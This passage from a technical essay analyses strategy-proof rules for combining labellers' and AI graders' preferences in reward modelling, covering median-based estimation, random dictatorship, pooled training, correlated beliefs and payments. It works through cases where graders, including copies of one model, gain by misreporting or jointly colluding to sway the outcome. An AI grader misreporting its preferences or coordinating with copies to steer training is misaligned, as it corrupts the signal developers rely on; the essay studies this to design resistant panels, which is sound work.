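To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem further and take medians of the labellers' weights. Their algorithm, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, uses maximum likelihood estimates (MLEs), which are the weights that make a labeller's answers most probable. It works as follows:

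1. For each labeller, compute the maximum likelihood estimate of its weights.
2. Around each estimate, draw a confidence set that contains the weights behind the labels with high probability. The set shrinks as the labeller compares more pairs.
3. Pick one list of weights from each labeller's set and take the median of each weight separately. Doing this for every possible choice gives a set of possible medians.
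4. Score each policy by the lowest average reward it gets under any of these medians.
5. Return the policy with the highest score.

Steps 4 and 5 make the algorithm pessimistic. If the data contain little information about how labellers value warnings, a policy that depends heavily on warnings gets a low score. This precaution is common when a system learns from a fixed dataset. Without it, the system could choose a policy that looks good only because of errors in the estimates.

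The median is useful here because of the assumption that a policy can set each feature's average over all prompts anywhere within that feature's range, whatever values the other features take. The achievable averages then fill a *hyperrectangle*, a box with any number of dimensions, and the best policy for a given list of weights sets each feature to its maximum if its weight is positive and to its minimum if its weight is negative.

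Only the signs of the median weights matter in that case. With an odd number of labellers and exactly known weights, the algorithm is equivalent to a separate majority vote on whether to maximise or minimise each feature. A labeller whose true weight on citations is 1 can't get more of them by reporting 100, because both weights are positive. Reporting a negative weight could only lead to fewer citations. Honest reporting is therefore best whatever the other labellers report.

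Estimation error weakens this to an approximate guarantee. Suppose a labeller's true weight for citations is 0.1, but the estimate could be off by 0.2 in either direction. The labeller can answer as if its weight were 1, to make sure that the estimate comes out positive. With d features, Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the gain from any misreport, with probability at least 1 − δ, by a constant times

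κ √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here κ measures how poorly the labeller's pairs cover the features that policies could use. For example, κ is large if the two options in a pair rarely differ in warnings. The developer chooses the pairs, so a labeller can't change κ by misreporting. To halve the bound, the developer needs four times as many comparisons from each labeller. The constant grows very quickly with the size of the rewards. If rewards can be as large as 5, the constant includes a factor of about 150. This is because labellers then answer almost every question the same way each time, so their answers give little information about the exact weights.

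Any remaining exaggeration doesn't make the policy worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a labeller's best strategies keep the true sign of every weight and at most exaggerate its size. This exaggeration makes the algorithm less likely to get the sign wrong. The estimated weights may still be misleading if a developer later uses them for something else.

### How close the median comes to the best policy

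The bound on the algorithm's shortfall in average reward has two parts. The first is proportional to √(d log(k/δ)/k) and comes from using the median instead of the mean. The second comes from estimation error. It is proportional to k√((d + log(k/δ))/n) and also depends on how well the data cover the best policy. Adding labellers reduces the first part but increases the second. If a developer triples the number of labellers, each one has to compare about nine times as many pairs to keep the second part from growing.

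According to the abstract published at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, the algorithm converges to the best policy as labellers and samples increase. This requires a further condition, because the proof treats the median weight as approaching the mean as the panel grows, which is true if weights are spread symmetrically but not in general. Suppose 60% of labellers give citations a weight of 1 and 40% give them −2. The median is 1, so the policy uses as many citations as possible. The mean is −0.2, so using as few as possible would give a higher average reward, and adding labellers in the same proportions would not change this.

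### When some combinations are not available

The guarantee against misreporting can fail if the feature vectors of the available policies don't fill a box. In one example, the only options are the earlier responses a and b, with features (1/2, 1/2) and (3/4, 0), and the three labellers have weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 1).

| Labeller 1's report | Median weights | Score of a | Score of b | Labeller 1's true reward |
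|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), honest | (1, 1) | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| (3, 0) | (3, 1) | 2 | 9/4 | 3/4 |

Labeller 1 gains by exaggerating a weight without changing its sign. If the policy could also choose (3/4, 1/2), the honest and exaggerated reports would both lead to that choice, so exaggerating would not help. With only a and b available, getting more of the first feature means giving up the second, so the sizes of the weights affect the choice.

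With two responses, a majority vote easily fixes the problem. Labellers 1 and 3 both prefer b, so b wins when everyone reports honestly. But if we add a third response that isn't on the line through a and b, all six rankings are possible, and the only unanimous, strategy-proof way to pick a single response is a dictatorship. In the earlier example of citations and warnings, the four combinations are the corners of a box and rules other than dictatorship also work, but removing any one combination leaves only dictatorships.

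A box is a strong assumption for language models. A response with a fixed word limit can't maximise both explanation and examples. For a dangerous request, the most helpful answer is usually also the riskiest, so no policy can have both the highest helpfulness and the lowest risk. Averaging over many prompts doesn't remove these trade-offs. Graders are also likely to disagree about them, so the assumption may fail where a panel most needs a good rule.

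### Measuring a model by its impact

Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the box assumption by looking at many small decisions instead of one large one. In their model, each query offers two options, and α is the list of differences between the options' features. A deployed model with weights θ chooses the first option with probability σ(α · θ). Its *impact* is the average over queries of

α × (σ(α · θ) − 1/2)

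This vector contains everything needed to calculate welfare. Its dot product with a grader's weights is the grader's average gain over a model that flips a coin on every query.

For example, suppose every query is a choice between a and b. The feature differences are (−1/4, 1/2), and a model that always chooses b has impact (1/8, −1/4). A grader with weights (1, 0) gains 1/8 over a coin flip, while one with weights (0, 1) loses 1/4.

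Welfare is linear in a model's impact but not in its weights. The possible impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, symmetric around zero. Each impact inside the shape belongs to exactly one model, if we ignore differences in weights that no query can detect. Impacts at the edge belong to models that make at least some choices with certainty, and ordinary models approach them only as their weights grow without limit. Total welfare is highest at the corner farthest in the direction of the graders' average weights.

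Wojtowicz and colleagues use an older result by Barberà and Peleg to describe every strategy-proof rule in terms of menus. The other graders' reports determine a menu of impacts for each grader, and the rule must select the grader's favourite item on that menu. A grader then has no reason to misreport, because its own report can't change the menu. In a majority vote of three between a and b, for instance, a grader's menu contains both options if the other two disagree, and only the option they chose if they agree. Such rules are hard to construct because a single result must be every grader's favourite from its own menu. No one has found an explicit list of the rules that achieve this, even for lotteries over a few outcomes.

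Reward models can be combined by voting on each query separately. Each grader's weights determine which option it prefers on each query, and a rule turns these votes into a probability of choosing each option. More votes for an option must never make it less likely, and a unanimous vote must decide the query. Any rule that meets these two conditions is strategy-proof, because a grader's total welfare is a sum over queries and its vote on one query affects only that query, so voting for its preferred option is always best. A designer can use majority voting on some queries and require a larger majority on others.

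A single model can match the average effect of these votes without reproducing each one. Suppose majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, and the three queries are equally common. The three feature differences cancel, so the impact is zero and the corresponding model chooses between the two options with equal probability on every query. Each grader gets the same average welfare as under the majority votes.

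The guarantee depends on each query having two options. If a panel has to choose the best of three responses to a prompt, a majority vote on each pair may produce a cycle, and the theorems about three or more outcomes apply again.

### Random dictatorship in a single model

Random dictatorship works for any number of responses and doesn't require linear rewards. The obvious way to train with it is to build a separate policy for each reward model and draw one at random for each prompt. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that when queries have two options and rewards are linear, a single policy can give each grader the same average welfare as this random draw.

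Suppose the only query is between a and b. Grader 1 prefers b and has a 2/3 chance of being drawn, while grader 2 prefers a and has a 1/3 chance. The single model therefore needs to choose b two thirds of the time. Weights of about (0.55, −1.11) achieve this, because they score b higher than a by 0.69, and σ(0.69) is about 2/3. These weights differ considerably from the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1). With many queries, the single model may choose differently from the lottery on a particular query, but the average effect is the same. If the graders agree on so many queries that the target impact is on the boundary of the possible impacts, a single model can come arbitrarily close to it.

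The designer has to fix the probabilities before the graders report, so they can't depend on how confident each grader claims to be.

Random dictatorship also doesn't guarantee any minimum share of the best possible welfare, when welfare means the gain over a coin flip. Suppose a panel decides whether to add a citation. A gets a reward of 10 with a citation and 0 without one. B and C each get 0 with a citation and 1 without one.

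| Method | Expected total reward | Gain over a coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| Always add the citation | 10 | 4 |
| Flip a coin | 6 | 0 |
| Random dictatorship | 4.7 | −1.3 |
| Majority vote | 2 | −4 |

Both strategy-proof rules do worse here than ignoring the graders, because neither accounts for A's much larger stake. The result is consistent with the guarantee of at least 1/k of the best total, since 4.7 is 47% of 10. That guarantee is based on reward measured from zero, while Wojtowicz and colleagues measure it from the coin flip. A developer should therefore compare a rule with both the best policy and a simple default.

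The loss from random dictatorship is small if the graders' weights are close together. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that it is at most the average distance between each grader's weights and the panel's mean weights, multiplied by a number that depends on the queries. The loss is therefore zero if all the graders have the same weights.

### Why pooled training can be strategy-proof

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that existing methods for learning from several labellers are manipulable. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback can be strategy-proof, but they study a different method and a different kind of label.

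Pessimistic Social Welfare estimates each labeller's weights separately and adds up the rewards, so a labeller that appears to care more has more influence. Ordinary training pools the labels without recording who gave them and fits one set of weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, if training and deployment have the same mix of queries, the fitted model has the same impact as a system that answers each query by asking a randomly chosen labeller for a label.

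Whether exaggeration helps then depends on how the labellers answer. Suppose labellers 1 and 2 have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) and face the same query between a and b. If they answer with the usual randomness, labeller 1 chooses b 56% of the time and labeller 2 chooses it 38% of the time, so the pooled model chooses b 47% of the time. If labeller 1 answers as if its weights were (10, 0), it chooses b 92% of the time, which raises the pooled model's rate to 65%. Labeller 1 always gains by exaggerating more, so it has no best report.

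Now suppose honest labellers always choose the response they prefer. Labeller 1 then chooses b every time, so exaggerating its weights changes nothing. Its only other option is to choose a, which would hurt it. Pooled training is then a case of voting query by query and is strategy-proof. If each labeller's chance of labelling a query is also the same for every query, the result is random dictatorship.

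| Method | What the labels show | What the method chooses | Does intensity count? | Strategy-proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic Social Welfare | Each labeller's weights | The policy with the highest total reward | Yes | No |
| Pessimistic Median of MLEs, with a box | Each labeller's weights | Each feature's maximum or minimum | Only through estimation error | Approximately |
| Pooled training, random labels | How often labellers prefer each option | A probability for each option | Yes | No |
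| Pooled training, consistent labels | Which option each labeller prefers | A probability for each option | No | Yes |

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the pooled model's impact approaches that of random dictatorship exponentially fast as labellers become more consistent. The rate depends on how close in value each labeller finds its most evenly matched pair. A labeller that finds some pairs almost equally good will still answer those pairs inconsistently, and can still gain by pretending to be sure.

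Whether a grader can gain by lying also depends on how the developer uses the trained model. The result by Wojtowicz and colleagues is about a model that keeps answering two-option queries with its fitted probabilities. If A in the running example falsely votes for z over y, that model chooses z over y more often, which A dislikes, and A gains nothing on the other pairs. But ordinary training on comparisons implements the Borda count, so if the developer uses the fitted scores to pick one winner among x, y and z, A can help x win by ranking y below z. Using reinforcement learning to push a model towards the highest-scoring responses has a similar effect, so the guarantee doesn't cover the standard method from start to finish.

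### Results on four datasets

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated how much welfare the different rules would produce for real people. They fitted a separate set of linear weights to each participant's choices in four datasets:

- Kidney allocation, where participants chose which of two patients should get a kidney, described by five features.
- 412 Food Rescue, where 19 people involved in a charity each made 45 choices about who should receive donated food.
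- Moral Machine, a collection of trolley problems about which group of characters a vehicle should spare.
- Community Alignment, where people from five countries compared language model responses. The analysis covers 2,387 annotators and describes the responses by 15 features derived from a text-embedding model.

Random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare in all four datasets, and the loss was smaller where majorities were larger. Participants in the kidney and food datasets mostly agreed on which features were good but disagreed about how much they mattered. In Moral Machine and Community Alignment, participants also disagreed about which features were good. Random dictatorship fails badly when a small group cares a lot about something and a large majority slightly prefers the opposite, but none of the datasets had this structure.

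On Community Alignment, some annotators still did worse than under coin flips, whether the rule was random dictatorship, ordinary pooled training or maximising total welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues can prevent this by setting a minimum welfare for every annotator, which lowers the average. But this floor gives people a new reason to misreport. Suppose A and C value a citation and a warning at 3 each, while B values a citation at −1 and a warning at 2. If the floor is what each grader would get from coin flips, honest reports lead to both additions, because B prefers having both to coin flips. If B claims not to care about warnings, the panel must decide citations by coin flip to meet the floor. B then keeps the warning and avoids the citation half the time.

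These results show what the rules would do with honest reports. The participants had no reason to influence the rules, so the data don't show how often people would manipulate a rule that allowed it, or how much welfare a strategy-proof rule would save.

They also depend on how well linear weights describe people's choices. On choices left out of the fitting, linear models predicted 87.8% of kidney choices, 74.5% of Community Alignment choices and 60.1% of Moral Machine choices, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding squared features clearly improved predictions only for kidney allocation, to 89.1%. When Wojtowicz and colleagues assumed these more complex preferences were the true ones, using the linear model to maximise welfare lost about 1% on the kidney data and at most 4% on the others. The rest of the prediction error could come from inconsistent answers, too little data per person,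 or features missing from the lists.

### From human labellers to AI graders

Neither paper tests AI graders, but some of their assumptions are easier to meet with software. A developer can ask an AI grader for many more comparisons than a person could provide, which reduces the estimation error in the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. If the grader is a linear formula, the developer can read its weights, so there is no estimation error. If the available policies also form a box, the median rule is exactly strategy-proof. Reading the weights doesn't reveal what the grader's supplier really wants, but under this rule the supplier has no reason to submit anything other than its true weights.

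A grader that always gives the same answer to the same question also fits the case where pooled training is strategy-proof. It is a poor fit for the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, which needs inconsistent answers to estimate the size of the weights. If a grader's answers vary, a developer could ask each question several times and keep only the most common answer. Under pooled training, this should leave less to gain from exaggeration, except on pairs that the grader rates almost equally. By the same reasoning, pooling stated probabilities instead of verdicts lets graders gain influence by overstating those probabilities.

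Shared features are harder to arrange. Many reward models end in a linear layer, which computes the score as a weighted sum of numbers inside the network. But those numbers differ between developers' models, so the weights aren't comparable and taking their median would be meaningless. The developer can instead fit a linear model to each grader's choices, using one public list of features for all graders, and measure how many choices the fit predicts. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that their guarantees are exact only if the features stay fixed and leave out nothing that matters to preferences. If a linear fit predicts three quarters of a grader's choices, honest reporting is best for the fitted preferences, but the grader may still gain by misreporting on the other quarter.

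The meaning of welfare also changes. Human labellers can stand for the people a model will affect, so their total reward is a reasonable goal. The same is true when each grader represents a hospital or department with its own needs. But if the graders are only instruments for judging quality, their reward has no value in itself, and the panel should aim for accurate decisions. Losing the intensity of a grader's preference then matters only to the extent that that intensity contained information about the response.

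## Whether similarity between graders removes the reason to misreport

Language models from different developers learn from much of the same text, so graders on a panel will often rank responses alike. If they always wanted the same outcome, none of them would have a reason to misreport. Whether partial similarity helps depends on which of these claims is true:

- *Each grader has few possible rankings.* Earlier sections covered this case, from single-peaked preferences to the linked domains where it doesn't help.
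- *Only some combinations of rankings can occur.* Each grader might be able to hold any of the six rankings of x, y and z, while certain sets of three rankings never occur together.
- *Each grader believes that the others resemble it.* Every combination can occur, but a grader that ranks z first thinks the others probably do too.

A high rate of agreement doesn't rule out any ranking or combination of rankings. Suppose three graders submit identical rankings of three answers on 99% of prompts, and any of the 216 possible combinations can occur on the rest. Strategy-proofness requires honesty to be best in all 216, however rare they are, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies in full. How often each combination occurs matters only under a weaker requirement, such as ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility, which averages over what the other graders might report.

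### Selecting the majority winner

An outcome is the *majority winner*, or Condorcet winner, if it beats every other outcome in a majority vote between the two. Suppose the graders' rankings always produce a majority winner, and the panel selects it. If w wins under honest reports and a grader prefers v, its honest report already ranks v above w. No misreport can add to v's support against w, so a majority still ranks w above v, and v can't become the majority winner. The rule is therefore strategy-proof, provided that a majority winner still exists after any misreport.

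With single-peaked preferences and an odd number of graders, the median rule selects the majority winner. But a majority winner can exist even when the outcomes don't lie on a line. Three graders can rank three responses in 216 combinations, of which only 64 are single-peaked on a given line but 204 have a majority winner. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (Brandt, Lederer and Tausch, 2023) also cites strong evidence that real elections usually have one.

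The economists Donald Campbell and Jerry Kelly proved that if the number of voters is odd and a majority winner always exists, selecting that winner is the only strategy-proof rule that has no dictator and lets every outcome win. Brandt and colleagues extended this result to rules that choose by lottery. They showed that every strategy-proof rule that can select each outcome with certainty is a mixture of dictatorships and the majority-winner rule.

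With four graders, pairwise votes can tie. The designer can break ties by adding one fixed ranking as an extra vote, and similar results then hold.

### Misreports that create a cycle

The guarantee covers only misreports that leave a majority winner. A grader can submit any ranking, including one that produces a cycle.

| Grader | True ranking | B misreports |
|---|---|---|
| A | x > y > z | x > y > z |
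| B | y > x > z | y > z > x |
| C | z > x > y | z > x > y |
| Result | x beats y and z | x beats y, y beats z, z beats x |

The panel now needs a fallback. If it selects y whenever there is a cycle, B gains. If it picks one of the three outcomes at random, B gains if x is worth less to it than the average of y and z. No other fallback solves the problem in general. Brandt and colleagues prove that if the number of voters is odd and we enlarge the set of allowed combinations of rankings to include any without a majority winner, only random dictatorships are strategy-proof and able to select each outcome with certainty. Their proof requires the enlarged set to be connected, which roughly means that small changes to the rankings can turn any combination into any other without leaving the set.

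The majority-winner rule can still reduce opportunities to manipulate. With three graders, three outcomes and a fixed fallback for cycles, some grader can gain by misreporting in 24 of the 216 combinations of honest rankings, or one in nine, compared with one in six under plurality voting with ties going to x. In half of the 24, the honest rankings already form a cycle. If the graders are similar enough that cycles never occur, some grader can gain in only 12 of the other 204 combinations.

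A designer could also discard the prompt whenever a cycle appears. If every grader ranks a discarded prompt below every other outcome, no grader gains by creating a cycle. But B might prefer a discarded prompt to a win for x, especially if its training gives it no reward in either case.

### Why excluding unanimous agreement does not help

Some panels might remove a response before the vote if every grader ranks it below the same other response. The graders then disagree about every remaining pair. With three graders and three responses, this kind of disagreement occurs in 102 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings. Excluding the other 114 might seem to make the theorem's conclusion easier to avoid, since the proofs rely on unanimous preferences.

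*Strategy-proofness on the Non-Paretian Subdomain* (Campbell and Kelly, 2015) shows that similarity between graders doesn't remove the reason to misreport. With at least three graders, any strategy-proof rule that can select three or more outcomes is still dictatorial. This required a new proof because every existing one used combinations of preferences in which everyone prefers one outcome to another, and the paper excludes those combinations. Part of the new proof is in *Two Theorems on the Range of Strategy-proof Rules on a Restricted Domain* (Campbell and Kelly, 2014).

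The result is different with two graders, because every rule then trivially counts as strategy-proof. Two graders that disagree about every pair of items have exactly opposite rankings. If one of them changes its report, the two reports are no longer an allowed combination, so the definition of strategy-proofness has no misreports to rule out. A designer should therefore check whether a theorem about restricted combinations covers the misreports that graders can really submit.

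Allowing more combinations can make a new rule possible. Suppose the number of graders is odd and we add back the combinations in which every grader ranks z first. A panel could select z in those cases and otherwise hold a majority vote between x and y. This is strategy-proof, because if x wins, at least one grader ranks x above z, so no other grader alone can produce a unanimous vote for z. But the rule is hardly useful, since one grader can prevent z from winning.

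### Three graders and a plurality vote

Even if any combination of preferences can occur, similarity can still reduce the reason to misreport by changing what graders expect of each other. Suppose three graders name their favourites, the outcome with the most votes wins, and a three-way tie goes to x. One grader ranks z > y > x. It assumes that the other two report honestly, and that each independently favours z with probability r and otherwise favours x or y with equal probability.

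| Other graders' favourites | Probability | Winner if it reports z | Winner if it reports y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both z | r² | z | z |
| One z, one y | r(1 − r) | z | y |
| One z, one x | r(1 − r) | z | x |
| One x, one y | (1 − r)²/2 | x | y |
| Both y | (1 − r)²/4 | y | y |
| Both x | (1 − r)²/4 | x | x |

Reporting y helps only when the others split between x and y. Reporting x never helps, because the grader ranks x last. Suppose z is worth 1 to the grader, y is worth v and x is worth 0. The expected gain from reporting y is then v(1 − r)²/2. The expected loss is r(1 − r)(2 − v), from the two cases in which reporting y stops z from winning. The grader therefore does best by honestly reporting z if r is at least v/(4 − v).

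| Value of y, if z is worth 1 and x is worth 0 | Smallest r for which honesty is best |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 |
| Just below 1 | Just below 1/3 |

Ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility requires honesty to be best for every v between 0 and 1, so r must be at least 1/3. This is a low bar, because even graders who chose their favourites at random would each share this grader's favourite a third of the time.

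Suppose the other two graders' favourites are independent, and let p_x, p_y and p_z be the probabilities that another grader favours x, y and z. Reporting y instead of z has probability 2p_x p_y of stopping x from winning and probability 2p_x p_z of making x win instead of z. If p_x is above zero, honesty is best for every utility function exactly when p_z is at least p_y, meaning the grader thinks its favourite, z, is at least as popular with the others as its second choice, y.

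Only graders that rank x last have this reason to misreport. x wins a three-way tie anyway, so a grader that ranks x second can't gain by voting for x instead of its favourite.

### Why independent beliefs fail

Suppose a grader can't infer anything about the others from its own ranking, so p_x, p_y and p_z are the same whatever it prefers. A grader that ranks z > y > x is honest for every utility function only if p_z ≥ p_y, and one that ranks y > z > x only if p_y ≥ p_z. The same grader could hold either ranking on different prompts, so both conditions must hold, which means p_y and p_z must be equal. If z is even slightly more popular than y, a grader that ranks y first and values z almost as much will sometimes gain by voting for z.

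Majumdar and Sen (2004), in *Ordinally Bayesian Incentive Compatible Voting Rules*, found the same pattern for voting rules in general. Many rules make honesty best on average if every ranking is equally likely, but the impossibility result holds again for almost all other independent beliefs. *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs*, by Leung, Lui and Pass (2018), considers voters who think that the others' rankings come independently from one distribution. If a rule treats voters alike, almost always selects an outcome that they all rank first, and keeps them honest whatever that distribution is, it must be close to random dictatorship.

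Correlation removes the conflict between the two conditions. A grader can expect whichever of y and z it ranks first to be more popular. Both conditions then hold by a margin, so small errors in the graders' beliefs don't break them. This is the central idea of *Incentive-compatible voting rules with positively correlated beliefs* (Bhargava, Majumdar and Sen, 2015).

Their definition of positive correlation is weak. For each k, a voter must think the others are more likely to all share its set of top k outcomes than to all share any other particular set of top k outcomes. The definition puts no condition on cases where the others disagree about which outcomes are in the top k.

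Bhargava and colleagues give a sufficient condition for a unanimous rule to keep voters honest under some beliefs of this kind, and under all beliefs close enough to them. The condition is that if a misreport helps against one set of reports from the other voters, it does at least as much damage against another set. In the plurality example, reporting y can improve the result from x to y, but it can also change it from z to x, which is a larger loss. They also claimed that this condition is necessary. *Correction to “Incentive-compatible voting rules with positively correlated beliefs”* (Bose and Roy, 2022) disproves that claim with an example in which several smaller losses together outweigh the gain. The claim that the condition is sufficient still holds.

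These beliefs may have to differ between voters. Bhargava and colleagues describe a two-voter rule that meets their condition, although no single set of joint probabilities makes honesty strictly best for both voters. A tiny difference is enough, but even that requirement could matter for graders that learn from the same record of decisions, since their beliefs would tend to converge.

### Plurality benefits from resemblance, but the Borda count does not

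A result of this kind starts with a rule and finds beliefs under which it makes honesty best. A designer usually has to choose a rule for graders whose beliefs are already given. Halpern, Li and Procaccia, in *Strategyproof Voting under Correlated Beliefs*, start from beliefs produced by several standard models of voting, all of which lead a voter to expect its favourite to do better than any given rival, other things being equal. Under all such beliefs, plurality voting makes honesty the best strategy on average.

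In the Mallows model, a ranking becomes less likely with each pair of outcomes that it orders differently from a central ranking. Suppose a grader ranks z > y > x, treats its own ranking as the central one, and thinks that each reversed pair halves the probability. It then believes that another grader favours z with probability 57%, y with 29% and x with 14%. Since it expects z to be more popular than y, honest reporting is best under plurality.

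The Borda count gives a grader a reason to misreport under the same beliefs. In a panel of two that breaks ties at random, a grader that honestly reports z > y > x gets its favourite, z, with probability 78%. Reporting z > x > y raises the probability to 84%. The misreport turns a tie between z and y into a win for z when the other grader ranks y > z > x. It lowers z's chances when the other grader ranks x first, but that is less likely.

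Here, similarity between graders creates the reason to misreport. If the other grader were equally likely to hold any of the six rankings, this misreport wouldn't change z's chance of winning. But a grader that expects others to resemble it also expects its second choice to be its favourite's strongest rival, so it has a reason to rank that second choice last.

Halpern and colleagues prove that the Borda count fails for any number of voters with beliefs of this type. Among rules that assign points by position, only plurality works when there are three candidates and enough voters. They also find cases where Copeland and maximin, two well-known rules based on pairwise votes, fail. Reward modelling usually amounts to a Borda count, so similar graders that know how the developer will use their comparisons may still gain by misreporting them.

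Plurality's advantage also depends on the type of correlation. *Robust incentive compatibility of voting rules with positively correlated beliefs* (Majumdar and Sen, 2021) studies a different class of positively correlated beliefs and shows that only a dictatorial rule can keep voters honest under every belief in that class while never selecting an outcome when all the voters prefer another. So a designer can't rely on a general impression that the graders are positively correlated.

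A grader may also expect some panel members to agree with it and others to oppose it. Bose and Roy give a sufficient condition for honest voting when positive and negative correlation coexist (*Ordinal Bayesian incentive-compatible voting rules with correlated belief under betweenness property*, 2023).

### How little the average guarantee can require

With two outcomes, strong enough correlation can make honesty best under every unanimous rule that treats graders alike. Lang and Mishra (2023), in *Symmetric reduced form voting*, give the exact condition. Suppose four graders each prefer that a response pass or fail, and let λ(k) be the probability that a particular set of k graders, and nobody else, prefers a pass. The condition requires all of the following:

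- 3λ(2) ≤ λ(1) + λ(4)
- 3λ(3) ≤ λ(1) + λ(4)
- 3λ(1) ≤ λ(0) + λ(3)
- 3λ(2) ≤ λ(0) + λ(3)

If the graders decide by independent coin flips, each λ(k) is 1/16 and the condition fails. It holds if unanimous passes and unanimous fails are likely enough. For example, if these two are equally likely and the other 14 combinations are equally likely among themselves, the graders need to be unanimous about 22% of the time, compared with 12.5% under coin flips.

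The first inequality can be illustrated with a strange rule that passes a response if one grader or all four vote for it, but fails it if two or three do. A grader that wants a pass gets one by voting for it if all or none of the other three do the same, and by voting against it if exactly one of them votes for it. Honesty is therefore best when λ(4) + λ(1) is at least 3λ(2). Correlated graders can meet this condition because each expects the others to vote as it does.

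The rule is still absurd because extra support can make a response fail, so honest reporting on average is a weak test of a rule. A designer choosing between two outcomes should use majority voting, which needs no assumption about beliefs. Lang and Mishra's condition covers only two outcomes, so it doesn't apply to panels that choose among three or more.

### Graders that know when they disagree

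In the plurality example, a grader stays honest partly because it doesn't know when its vote for z will be wasted. If it could see that the other two favour x and y, it would gain by voting for y and would no longer need to average over the other reports they might have made.

A grader doesn't need to predict the others perfectly to gain by misreporting. Suppose r is 0.8 on half of the prompts, where the graders largely agree, and 0.2 on the other half, which are controversial. The average is 0.5, well above 1/3. But on a controversial prompt, x wins with probability 48% if the grader reports honestly and 32% if it votes for y. If x is worth nothing to the grader and y is worth more than two thirds as much as z, it gains by misreporting whenever it recognises such a prompt.

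A high average r may not remove the reason to misreport, even if the grader can't tell the two types of prompt apart. Over all prompts, the others split between x and y 17% of the time and between x and z 16% of the time. Voting for y instead of z therefore makes x slightly less likely to win, and a grader that values y almost as much as z gains from this. If r were 0.5 on every prompt, these figures would be 12.5% and 25%, and voting honestly would be best. The average doesn't show that the other two graders tend to disagree with this one on the same prompts.

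Designers often choose specialist graders because they disagree in useful ways, but fixed roles also make their votes easier to predict. Suppose x is a refusal and one grader, a safety specialist, always favours it. A second grader that ranks z > y > x then only needs to predict the third grader's vote. If the third grader probably favours y, the second does better by voting for y than for z.

Larger panels reduce this problem only slowly. In *Voting with Coarse Beliefs*, Leung, Lui and Pass (2018) consider a voter who expects all the others to split evenly between two rivals of its favourite. With n voters, it can gain an amount proportional to 1/√n by switching to the rival it prefers. They avoid this by repeatedly eliminating candidates that trail the leader by more than roughly √n votes. Their method is meant for electorates of more than 10,000 and offers little protection to a panel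 of three.

A grader can also learn from training when to misreport, without explicit beliefs. The condition on p_z and p_y should therefore hold separately for each type of prompt the grader can distinguish, and a developer may not know what these types are.

### Measured similarity between AI judges

Kohli (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.391 between AI judges, which gives some idea of how similar they are. If two judges are each right 70% of the time, this correlation means that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong 57% of the time, compared with 30% if their errors were independent.

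Shared errors make a panel less accurate and cause problems for schemes that score graders against each other. But under plurality voting they can reduce the incentive to misreport, because when one grader mistakenly favours z, others are more likely to favour it too. The threshold for r in the plurality example is no higher than chance, so a designer doesn't need to choose very similar graders to reach it.

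However, an error correlation can't substitute for r, which describes which of several responses other graders favour, given one grader's own ranking. Kohli's judges assigned labels and had no stake in the result. Judges can make correlated errors about facts and still have opposed interests if different suppliers train them to favour different products.

A designer can test the condition more directly for a panel of three. The designer first collects rankings in a setting without consequences, then selects the prompts where one grader ranks z > y > x. On those prompts, the other two graders should split between x and z at least as often as they split between x and y. The designer repeats the comparison for y > z > x, for each grader and for each type of prompt that a grader might recognise. This can take a lot of data, because distinguishing split rates of 16% and 17% takes about 13,000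 prompts for a single ranking.

### Copies of one model

Copies of a model resemble each other more than any other graders do, but they can also misreport together. The calculations so far assume that the other graders stay honest when one changes its report. This is a poor assumption for copies. A training update to their shared weights can change all their reports at once, and a copy may be able to work out that the others will respond to a prompt the same way it does.

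Suppose a panel of five uses plurality voting and breaks any tie involving x in favour of x. Two graders are copies that rank z > y > x. Of the other three, two rank x first and one ranks y first.

| Reports from the copies | Votes for x | Votes for y | Votes for z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both report z | 2 | 1 | 2 | x |
| One reports z, one reports y | 2 | 2 | 1 | x |
| Both report y | 2 | 3 | 0 | y |

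As long as one copy reports honestly, the other can never gain by misreporting, whatever the remaining three graders report. But if both misreport, they can change the winner from x to y, which a test that varies one grader's report at a time would miss.

Similarity between the copies does not remove their reason to misreport here. If the other three graders' favourites are independent, the copies have no reason to misreport together if and only if z is at least as popular as y among those three. A designer who counts the copies' agreement when estimating r will therefore overestimate how safe the panel is from misreporting.

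Selecting the majority winner prevents joint misreports if the panel still has a majority winner after the misreport. For a group to change the winner from w to v, at least one member must move v above w in its report. That member truly prefers w, so the change leaves it worse off. If the group consists of copies with the same ranking, all of them are worse off. But several copies can together create a cycle that one could not create alone. Brandt and colleagues show that on most larger sets of combinations, only a dictatorship prevents every kind of joint misreport.

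Random dictatorship fails this stricter test because graders with different favourites may agree to name a compromise that they all prefer to a random draw among their true favourites. Copies of a model that share the same ranking can't gain this way, because any copy drawn already picks their shared favourite. But if every grader is equally likely to be drawn, having more copies makes that favourite more likely to win. A designer can prevent this advantage by assigning a fixed probability to each model and dividing it among that model's copies.

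## Charging graders for their effect on the outcome

Under the mean score, B can make y win by misreporting a 0 for x, and it faces no penalty. If each grader has to pay for the loss its report causes the others, B pays more for the misreport than it gains from it, and the panel can keep selecting the response with the highest total.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because payments narrow the preference domain. An outcome is now a response together with what each grader pays, and we assume that a grader cares only about its value for the response minus its own payment. Economists call such preferences *quasi-linear*. B therefore prefers getting x for free to getting x for 1 point, and if it values y one point more than x, it will pay up to 1 point to switch from x to y. The assumption allows all six rankings of x, y and z but excludes most rankings of responses combined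 with payments.

### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment

William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed the standard payment rule between 1961 and 1973. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule works as follows:

1. Select the response with the highest total score.
2. For each grader, find the highest total that the other graders give to any response.
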